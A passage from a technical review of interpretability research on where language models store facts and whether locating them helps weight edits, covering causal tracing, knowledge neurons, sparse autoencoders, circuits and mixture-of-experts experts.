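| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The main paths fit the earlier evidence that the models finish processing the subject fairly early. A single layer was rarely enough. Most of Qwen's main paths skipped layers, as the word "non-contiguous" in the paper's title suggests, but two-thirds of Llama's used every layer up to their end.

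A path is a set of whole layers, including their attention and MLP parts. A layer on it might retrieve some of the answer, prepare the subject for retrieval, or convert an attribute into a form the rest of the model can use. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but conclude that knowledge is stored across several layers. Their results show more directly that the model needs several layers to compute the answer. One of those layers could still hold most of the information specific to Merkel.

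Sometimes the answer also depended on information that moved from the subject to later tokens before the path ended. When the researchers kept only the final vector and replaced the subject's earlier activations with those from the other prompt, Llama failed on 44.5 percent of main paths and Qwen on 56.1 percent. For these facts, finding the layer where lookup seems complete would not identify everything later tokens use.

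### What a second path means

The alternative paths suggest the model can compute the same answer in more than one way. McGrath and colleagues had already found self-repair when they removed layers at the end of the prompt. Hochman and colleagues found redundancy at the subject. They also joined the start of a main path to the end of an alternative one, and at least one such combination worked for 35.4 percent of prompts in Llama and 32.8 percent in Qwen.

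This does not show that the model stores two copies of the fact. The researchers counted two paths as different if their layers were not all the same, so the paths may share an important layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also shows that changing the inputs can lead a search to find circuits with different structures that perform the same function. There may therefore be fewer separate mechanisms than paths.

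The search method also affects the result. To test whether the Gates activations distorted the paths, Hochman and colleagues replaced them with the vector from the last path layer. The number of steps in the main paths hardly changed, but the alternative paths ended later, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in Llama and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen. The depth of the alternative paths therefore depends partly on the intervention. The search also tries only a few of the possible combinations, so it may have missed many workable paths.

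Hochman and colleagues do not know whether the model uses the deeper layers this way without intervention. The alternative paths may be remnants of training that normally do nothing. Whether they are normally active matters less to someone trying to erase a fact, because disabling the main path might bring a dormant one into use. The experiment does not test this possibility, since it reroutes activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

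### Facts learned in fine-tuning

Most experiments on recall change activations, which makes it hard to tell whether a component retrieved a fact or passed it along. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, swapped weights instead. They took a pretrained model and a copy fine-tuned on new facts, then combined the two while processing a single prompt. For component c at token t, they used

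θ_c(t) = θ_c(pretrained) if γ_c(t) = 0

θ_c(t) = θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1

The values of γ specify where the combined model uses the fine-tuned weights. If the combined model can complete a new fact that the pretrained model could not, those weights must have contributed.

The main experiment used 1,000 invented films with real actors. For each film the researchers generated five short articles and five question-answer examples, then fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1 on this text. A test prompt named one actor and asked for a co-star. They counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the model's top five predictions.

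Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all the performance of the fully fine-tuned model. Using them only at the other positions gave almost no correct answers. In some cases, using them at just one of the two positions was enough. A model could therefore add the new information while processing the actor's name (enrichment) or retrieve it at the end of the prompt (recall). Recall could work even when the pretrained weights had processed the name and added nothing about the new film.

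To study the recall route more closely, Nief and colleagues used the fact that models trained on "A starred with B" usually fail to learn "B starred with A". They trained one model on both directions and another on only one. The second model learned the kind of task but not the reversed relation used in the test. They grafted weights from the first model into the second at the last token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting the attention output matrices and MLP layers in the last quarter of the network recovered most of the performance.

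Late MLP layers play a larger part here than in Geva and colleagues' account of extraction. The difference may come from the methods. Blocking attention prevents the last token from getting any information about the subject, whereas grafting keeps the attention the task needs and changes only what the model does with the information. GPT-2 XL and Pythia also had much weaker recall routes than the two newer models.

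The results depend on fine-tuning, which may store facts differently from the much longer pretraining. Most of the facts were also artificial and came in repetitive sentences. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about recent films, the two positions together still recovered nearly all the performance, but each route alone was weaker. Finding the right token position also doesn't identify a small set of weights, because a transformer uses the same matrices at every token. Grafting at the actor's name brought in the fine-tuned version of every matrix.

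### Whether a fact has a limited location

The argument's first premise is that a fact sits in a limited, identifiable set of parameters. In the models studied here, which have about 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the evidence suggests that much of the lookup happens in a limited region. For athletes' sports in Pythia, this was roughly five MLP layers. Knowing the region narrows an editor's search, but those layers also process every other athlete, and the researchers could not find the part responsible for Michael Jordan's sport.

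The premise could still be true if the relevant weights are few but scattered. *One Mask to Rule Them All* cites earlier work that found small subnetworks, spread over several layers, that maintain particular facts. An editor would need to find such a subnetwork and any attention heads or late MLP layers that can supply the answer independently of it.

The premise is false if "limited" means that one layer holds the whole fact and provides the only route to it. Several layers usually have to process the subject, attention heads may hold some associations themselves, and a fine-tuned model can retrieve a new fact at the end of the prompt without enriching the subject first. Yet ROME usually changes the answer by editing one matrix. If other routes to "Seattle" remain, the edit must override or block them.

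## Neurons, features and circuits as the unit of location

A whole layer is a coarse location for one fact, since the layers that look up Michael Jordan's sport also process every other athlete. Researchers have tried smaller units, including single neurons, features, circuits of connected components, and the experts in mixture-of-experts models. For editing, it matters whether researchers have used a unit to make a lasting change to the weights or only a temporary change to the activations.

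### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons that express particular facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. Their version had 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For the fact (Ireland, capital, Dublin), they gave the model prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

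score = w ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

Here w is the neuron's normal activation, P is the probability of "Dublin" as a function of the neuron's activation, and P′ is the slope of P. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation goes from zero to w.

An ordinary gradient is only the slope at the end of this path. Suppose the probability of "Dublin" climbs from 0.2 to 0.7 as a neuron's activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat until the neuron reaches its normal activation of 2. The slope there is zero, although the neuron raises the probability by 0.5. The average slope along the path is 0.25, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives the correct 0.5.

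For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest. Of these, they kept only the ones that recurred across most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact, to exclude neurons that respond to a particular wording. They adjusted this second threshold until facts had between two and five neurons on average, so the small final average, 4.13, is partly a result of their choice. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and facts with different relations shared almost none.

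Setting the activations of a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling them increased it by 31 percent. The first result partly follows from how the researchers chose the neurons, because the integral they used equals the drop in probability from switching a neuron off when only that neuron varies. Sentences from the web provide more independent evidence. The neurons were much more active on sentences that had originally contained both the subject and the object, with the object then hidden, than on sentences that had contained only the subject.

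Dai and colleagues also made lasting edits by changing the model's weights. In the output vectors of about four knowledge neurons per fact, they subtracted the embedding of the old answer and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction for 34.4 percent of facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. In another test, they tried to erase a whole relation by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. Perplexity on statements about people's place of birth doubled, while perplexity on other relations rose by about 1 percent.

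Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same selection method to grammar. In BERT, it picked out one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can describe a singular noun but tends to appear with plural ones. The researchers concluded that the neuron tracks which words occur together, not a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed at most 5.2 percent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. For facts, they cite earlier tests in which knowledge-neuron edits succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time.

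Niu and colleagues make a similar objection to ROME. After an edit changed "dentist" to "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. They therefore argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

A model may use its MLP layers for both grammar and facts, so finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that the method fails for facts. The low success rates are a bigger problem for anyone editing the model. A neuron can measurably affect an answer without determining it. Dai and colleagues measured neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, and most of the neurons they identified were in the top layers. Some of these may therefore help to extract facts that the model looks up elsewhere.

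### More facts than neurons

Single neurons may have so little control partly because a model has too few of them to give each fact its own. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) point out that Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, has some 230,000 neurons but learned from about 2 trillion tokens of text. Elhage and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Toy Models of Superposition*, noting that a large model presumably has fewer neurons than the number of little-known people it knows about.

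A network can represent more things than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Researchers call this superposition. For example, a layer with four neurons could represent six landmarks by switching on a different pair for each.

| Landmark | Neurons switched on |
|---|---|
| Space Needle | 1 and 2 |
| Eiffel Tower | 1 and 3 |
| Colosseum | 1 and 4 |
| Big Ben | 2 and 3 |
| Taj Mahal | 2 and 4 |
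| Sydney Opera House | 3 and 4 |

If each active neuron has the value 1, a later layer can test for the Space Needle by adding neurons 1 and 2 and subtracting 1. The result is 1 for the Space Needle and zero or less for every other landmark. But if the Space Needle and the Sydney Opera House are active together, all four neurons are on and the tests for all six landmarks give 1. The scheme works only if few landmarks are active at once. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a toy network that could represent more features as each became sparser, or less often active.

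In this example, each neuron helps represent three landmarks. Switching off neuron 1 to erase the Space Needle would also weaken the signals for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and would leave half of the Space Needle's signal in place. One layer of Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, which form about 42 million pairs, though overlaps limit how many the model could use. If models store facts this way, a direction across many neurons is a better unit of location than a single neuron.

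### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to find such directions. A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one point in a language model, turns it into a much longer list of feature activations f, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, write the standard version as

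f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The matrix W_e is the encoder, W_d is the decoder, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The terms b, b_e and b_d are constant offsets. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the feature activations and discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Some versions instead keep only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. In the landmark example, a successful autoencoder would turn four neurons into six features, one for each landmark. The Space Needle's decoder vector would point along (1, 1, 0, 0).

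The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. People usually label a feature from the texts that activate it. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a label does not show how removing the feature would change the model. They compared decoder vectors directly with the unembedding matrix and found that only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B clearly promoted a coherent group of words.

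Researchers can tie a feature to a fact by finding features that are active on prompts about the fact, setting them to zero and measuring how far the probability of the right answer falls. Zeroing a feature subtracts its decoder vector, multiplied by its activation, from the model's activations. This change lasts for one run, and making it permanent is harder because the features belong to the autoencoder and no single weight in the language model corresponds to one of them.

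A transcoder has a similar design but learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features describe what the layer computes. A cross-layer transcoder also lets each feature contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at each layer, whereas a cross-layer transcoder can represent it once. Having one feature instead of several makes the model's computation easier to follow, but if that feature contributes to ten layers, an editor cannot tell from it which layer to change.

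### Features compared with neurons

Chen and colleagues compared features with neurons as units of factual knowledge in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on every layer. For each fact, they removed the most active features and measured the relative drop in the correct answer's probability. They also scored each unit's interpretability as the correlation between its real activations and a language model's predictions of when it would be active.

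| Unit | Probability drop, 2B | Probability drop, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the residual stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Features of the MLP activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Removing one feature from the residual stream after the MLP cut the probability by about 0.6, roughly three times the effect of removing one neuron. Features also responded more selectively. The researchers took the features associated with five relations and gave the model sets of 2,591 facts, varying the share about those relations from 0 to 100 percent. The features' average activation rose steadily with that share, while the neurons' average started well above zero and changed little.

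The comparison favors the residual stream, which carries everything earlier layers have added, whereas one neuron contributes only a small part of one layer's output. Features of the MLP activations are a fairer match for neurons, and they still did much better than the neurons. Some of the drop may come from the method, because the researchers replaced the model's activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which is never perfect.

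Chen and colleagues then used features to edit weights, with a method called FeatureErase. For each chosen feature, it finds the MLP neurons the feature depends on most and sets the matching weights in the MLP's output matrix to zero. They tested it on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, which they had taught the models by fine-tuning. After the edit, the models failed to give the private answer about 80 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after erasing whole neurons. With reworded questions, these rates fell to about 70 and 25 percent.

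Features have therefore supported a lasting edit, FeatureErase, but it can only erase a fact, not install a new answer. It also works only with autoencoders trained on MLP layers, not on the residual stream, where features had the largest effect. The edited models answered only about 70 percent of unrelated questions correctly, which is far better than the 20 percent after neuron edits but still poor if the aim is to remove a few facts without affecting others.

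### Separating a city's country from its continent

A large drop in probability doesn't show that a feature stands for one fact. If removing a feature makes "Dublin" less likely, the feature could represent the capital of Ireland, Ireland in general or European cities. *RAVEL* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of a subject without changing the others.

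Chaudhary and Geiger tested four sparse autoencoders on the smallest GPT-2 model. They ran the model on one city, such as Toronto, and replaced the values of some features with those for another city, such as Tokyo. They trained a mask to select which features to replace. If the selected features encoded the country and not the continent, the model should place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. The test used 40 cities whose country and continent the model knew.

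They compared the autoencoders with neurons, by which they mean the individual numbers in the residual stream vector. They also tested distributed alignment search, which trains on examples of the desired result to find directions that carry a chosen attribute. These are the percentages at layer 1 for changing the country.

| Unit | Country changes | Continent stays the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
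| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 |
| Best sparse autoencoder | 95 | 51 | 73 |
| Distributed alignment search | 94 | 93 | 94 |

Leaving the model alone would score about 50, because neither the country nor the continent would change. The best autoencoder was therefore only about halfway between doing nothing and complete success. Across layers, it performed about as well as the neurons, and the other three autoencoders did worse. At layer 1, replacing the activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions also damaged the model's knowledge of the cities, even without swapping any features. The model kept 95 percent of that knowledge with the best autoencoder and almost none with the worst.

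The success of distributed alignment search shows that the model has separate directions for country and continent, which the autoencoders failed to isolate. In *RAVEL*'s tests on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a version of this search that trains on several attributes at once also did best. An editor who knows which attribute to change may therefore do better with a method that uses this knowledge. All these interventions changed activations, so they do not show that editing weights along the same directions would work.

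### Following a fact through two steps

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that the state was Texas or had memorized the answer.

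First they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to replace the MLP layers. They kept the original attention patterns for the prompt and added error terms for what the transcoder failed to reproduce. They then built an attribution graph, in which nodes are features and links show how strongly one feature affects another. They removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

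In the graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". There was also a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "Austin". Because the graph describes the stand-in model, the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those that prepare the model to name a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

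This is good evidence that Haiku uses an intermediate "Texas" step, but the intervention was temporary and did not identify the weights that connect Dallas with Texas. If an edit moved Dallas to another state, the two-step route might produce that state's capital while the shortcut still favored Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then capture only a small part of the mechanism. Since the method takes the attention patterns as given, it doesn't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another. If recalling a fact depends on where a head attends, the graphs would miss part of how the model recalls it.

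### Whether features are stable enough to be locations

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can find different features, though they should find the same ones if features were real parts of the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of them. Autoencoders trained on a much smaller Pythia model shared 42 percent. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a sensible label does not show that a second autoencoder would find the same feature.

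Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other autoencoders. This figure is not directly comparable with the 30 percent because they used a different model and different autoencoders, and matched only decoder vectors. The features that nearly always reappeared accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next token. Features that almost never reappeared were rarer and often responded to surface details such as fragments of words.

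The unstable features differed between runs, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space. The autoencoders seem to divide this region in different ways. If a fact lies there, the evidence would better support calling the whole region its location than any one feature, but editing the region would also disturb whatever else it represents.

Critics also question whether features are the right tool for a task like editing. The position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews several negative results. On a set of 113 classification tasks, including recognizing the names of basketball players, classifiers that used autoencoder features did no better than classifiers that used the model's original activations. In another study, prompting and fine-tuning were both better than features at making a model's answers include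 a chosen concept. Results like these led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that these tasks all begin with a known concept, and that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified. They acknowledge that some newer methods do better with known concepts. Editing a fact usually begins with a known concept, since the editor knows the old and new answers. Checking the result may be closer to discovery, because the editor doesn't know how else the model still represents the old answer.

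### Knowledge circuits

A fact's location might instead be a set of connected components. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, treat a model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. They remove one connection at a time by setting what it carries to zero, and calculate

S = log P(answer | full graph) − log P(answer | graph without the connection)

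If S is below a chosen threshold, they remove the connection permanently and move on to the next. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

In GPT-2 Medium, circuits with less than 10 percent of the connections kept over 70 percent of the model's performance, measured by how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens. On the facts used to find the circuits, the full model scored 98 percent and the circuits 73 percent. On a separate set of test facts, the circuits scored 47 percent and the full model 44 percent, while random circuits of the same size failed completely. Results varied widely by type of fact. The circuit scored 36 percent against the full model's 16 on the country of a landmark, but only 13 percent against 93 on the color of the inside of a fruit.

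Each of these circuits covers a type of fact, such as the languages of countries, so it does not separate France's language from Spain's. The researchers also traced single prompts. For "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 responded to the relation and produced words such as "language", while another head brought information from "France" to the end of the prompt. The MLP in layer 17 then combined contributions like these, and "French" became the leading answer. Changing only that MLP would not change the second head's output, which already favored "French" and also reached the final answer directly.

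Yao and colleagues used circuits to examine weight edits, not to choose where to make them. After a ROME edit with "Intel" as the new answer, an attention head that had copied "controller" from the subject extracted "Intel" instead. After fine-tuning, the first MLP layer on its own pushed the output strongly toward "Intel". Both edits also made the model name Intel as the creator of Windows Server. The circuit search changes activations only temporarily, though other researchers have since used circuits to guide weight edits.

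### Experts in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into parts. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing*, described earlier, tested experts by restoring their outputs. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* instead uses the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in one language and wrongly in another. The researchers asked GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 30 billion) the same questions in 12 to 42 languages. Both models have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and send each token to eight of them.

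For each question, the researchers looked for experts that the model used more in the languages where it answered correctly. They left out the first and last few layers, and also any expert that was prominent across many questions, since such an expert probably had a more general function. They then switched off the remaining experts, about 20 of some 6,000, and asked the question again.

| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
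|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number, at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row shows that most of the effect was specific to the question. But GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. Switching off experts also corrected a few wrong answers, which suggests that the models can sometimes reach an answer by another route. The experts for a fact were spread across many layers, and making the model use them more did not help it answer in the languages where it had failed.

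The method can't be applied to a fact that a model gets right in every language, and such facts may be the hardest to remove. It also gives only a coarse location. In Qwen3, an expert has between 4 and 5 million weights, so the 17 or so experts found for a typical question contain nearly 80 million. The researchers only changed which experts the model used during a run, and they do not claim that those experts store the fact. Anyone making a lasting edit would still have to decide which of those weights to change.

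## Whether a fact's traced location predicts where an edit works

If edits work best where a localization method finds facts, the method could help decide which weights to change. Causal tracing is the natural method to test, because researchers used its results to choose the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with edit success for each fact and found almost no connection.

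Their experiment tests whether a layer's high tracing effect for a fact predicts that an edit there will work well. Many researchers also make the reverse inference, that a layer stores a fact because an edit there succeeded. The two inferences need separate evidence. Suppose edits succeeded 99 percent of the time at the layer that stores a fact and 90 percent at other layers. Knowing the storage layer would help an editor avoid most failures, but one successful edit would be very weak evidence that a layer stores the fact, because edits succeed nearly as often at other layers.

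### Tracing and editing the same facts

For each of the 652 facts they had traced in GPT-J, Hase and colleagues measured the tracing effect at every layer, restoring the MLP outputs of five neighboring layers at a time and keeping the highest value across the tokens. They then used ROME to install the false answer in separate edits at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, and recorded the rewrite score for each.

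ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6. Facts with stronger tracing effects at that layer tended to have slightly lower rewrite scores there, but they should have had higher scores if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation was −0.13, which accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in scores. At most other layers it was close to zero. The average rewrite score at layer 6 was 0.99, even though tracing effects for many of the facts peaked at other layers.

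The researchers also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score across all the layers, and judged each by its R², the share of the variance in the scores that it explains. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Both together explained 94.8 percent, so tracing added only 0.1 percentage points.

Meng and colleagues found better agreement between tracing and editing because they compared averages over many facts. Suppose three facts have their strongest tracing effects at layers 3, 6 and 9, but all three are easiest to edit at layer 6. The average of the peaks is layer 6, the best layer to edit, but choosing each fact's layer from its own trace would give the wrong layer for two of them.

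The result concerns only traced locations, so a method that found the weights that store a fact might still predict where edits work. Hase and colleagues tried a second localization method, in which they set the MLP outputs at the subject to zero and measured how much the right answer's probability fell. This did not predict edit success either, so the noise used in tracing probably doesn't explain the result. But zeroing, like tracing, measures an effect on the output and can miss where the fact is stored.

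### How much variation there was to predict

The figure of 94.7 percent makes the choice of layer seem more important than it was. ROME's average rewrite score was above 0.96 at every layer tested except layer 28, GPT-J's last. No attention follows the MLP in that layer, so a change at the subject has almost no way to reach the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply an average score close to zero at layer 28. The gap between that layer and the rest would give the choice of layer a very high R² even if the other layers were interchangeable.

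The high scores also left little for tracing to predict, since no measure can do much to separate better edits from worse ones at a layer where nearly all score about 0.99. The other outcomes and editing methods are therefore a fairer test. The table shows the percentage of variance explained when the edit installs a false answer.

| Outcome and method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
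| Rewrite score, ROME | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Rewrite score, fine-tuning one layer | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Rewrite score, MEMIT on five layers | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Paraphrase score, ROME | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Neighborhood score, ROME | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three scores, ROME | 62.0 | 62.9 |

These results answer much of the objection. The choice of layer left about 70 percent of the variance in paraphrase scores unexplained, and tracing explained only 2.4 percentage points of that. Even this small gain may not help an editor, because R² does not show whether a stronger tracing effect goes with a better or worse edit. The relationship between the tracing effect and the average of the three scores was somewhat negative at most layers. Neither the layer nor the tracing effect explained much of the variation in damage to neighboring facts.

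A fact spread over many layers might be partly stored wherever an editor works, which would hide any benefit from locating it. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 74 facts with concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak had at least half the peak effect. Tracing still added only 0.2 points. They also used the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its change, and found no positive correlation at any layer. Results for GPT-2 XL and the zsRE dataset were similar.

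The regressions do not account for how hard each fact is to edit. A fact stored strongly in the model might have strong tracing effects at many layers and also be hard to edit at all of them. Comparing different facts at one layer could then show a negative correlation, even if the best place to edit each fact were the layer with its strongest tracing effect. Ruling this out would require comparing different layers for the same fact.

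### Making the edit resemble the trace

Because causal tracing restores a right answer while these edits install a false one, Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems to test whether a fact's traced location would better predict edit success when the edit more closely resembled tracing. The examples in the table use the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the figures cover ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five layers.

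| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variance in rewrite score explained by layer | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make "Sweden" more likely | 68–95% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 7–75% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 64–93% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 38–91% | 1.1 points |
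| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" more likely when noise hides the subject | 35–70% | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing matches causal tracing most closely because it uses the same noisy input and has the same target. It also showed the strongest connection, but the explained variance rose only 3.2 points, from 63.4 to 66.6 percent. The researchers attribute the connection to the noisy input, because amplification has the same target without the noise and showed a smaller effect. Fact forcing has little practical use, since nobody needs to edit a model's answers to noisy prompts.

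The erasure result matters more to someone who wants to remove dangerous information, and for erasure, tracing added almost nothing to predictions of where an edit would work. However, the score does not distinguish a hidden fact from a removed one.

Hase and colleagues caution against extending their conclusions too far. They used short English prompts about simple facts, models of at most 6 billion parameters, and a small set of localization and editing methods. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, but they did not test whether tracing predicts the best token for each fact.

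### How an edit can work where the fact is not stored

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates across five or ten others. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a mechanism that could make this possible. The mechanism builds on the patching problem described earlier, in which a patch changes the answer through a pathway the model was not using.

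The mechanism depends on the shape of W_proj. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this matrix maps 3,072 neuron activations to 768 numbers, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions. Adding a vector from this space to the activations changes them but not the MLP's output.

The paper uses a tiny network with three hidden numbers to illustrate the problem. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x). The network outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. The first two numbers are like MLP neurons, and the third is like the residual stream, which bypasses the MLP. The first neuron carries the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is in the null space. The second neuron could change the output but is dormant, since it is always zero.

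Suppose researchers run the network on an input of 1 and try to make it behave as if the input were 5. The hidden numbers are (1, 0, 1) when the input is 1 and (5, 0, 5) when it is 5.

- Copying only the first neuron's value gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1.
- Copying only the second neuron's value changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs.
- Copying both neurons' values also gives (5, 0, 1), so the output is again 1.
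- Patching along a direction that mixes the two neurons equally adds 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The last patch works because the difference in the unused neuron changes the dormant one. A researcher who saw only the output might conclude that the MLP direction stores the input, although these neurons normally contribute nothing to the answer.

The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. The researchers trained patches along single directions to change the model's answers, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The patches worked, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed each direction's null-space component. Replacing the whole MLP activation also had a negligible effect.

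To connect this with ROME, they wrote a ROME edit as a change of (b · x)a in the MLP's output. Here x is the list of neuron activations, a is a vector that pushes the model toward the new answer, and b · x is a number that determines how strong the push is. They then looked for a direction v in the neuron activations that could produce nearly the same change without altering any weights. Subtracting (v · x)v from the activations changes the output by

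−(v · x) W_proj v

The best v has two components:

v = αW⁺a + u

W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_proj, so W_proj turns the activation W⁺a into a. The first component, scaled by α, therefore provides the push toward the new answer. The second component, u, is in the null space of W_proj, so W_proj u is zero and u provides no push of its own. But u still affects v · x, which sets the strength of the push. The researchers chose u to make that strength match the ROME edit's as closely as possible across inputs.

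In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention was very similar to ROME in its rewrite scores and in how much it disturbed the layer's output overall. When the researchers removed u, every rewrite score fell below 0.001 because the activations no longer triggered the push strongly enough, even though its direction had not changed.

An edit of this kind needs activations that distinguish the subject and an output matrix that can produce the necessary change. An MLP layer can meet both conditions without storing the fact. In the task with John and Mary, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction that changed the model's answers.

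An edit can legitimately use a dormant pathway, because an edit is supposed to change the model. It is a mistake, called an interpretability illusion, to conclude from the edit's success that the layer stored the fact. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* also acknowledges that the true explanation of a model's computation is hard to define. The MLP might contain two active pathways that normally cancel out, although the researchers think this unlikely. Their evidence is also weaker for layer 18, where ROME usually edits GPT-2 XL, because that layer is just outside the range where the match was close. The redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found may be another reason edits work at many layers.

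### From a successful edit to a location

Wang and Veitch came to doubt this inference by studying truthfulness instead of a single fact. They used Alpaca 7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and gave it questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

They first repeated an existing method. They trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then shifted each selected head's output along the direction that best separated true and false answers. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This seems to be strong evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

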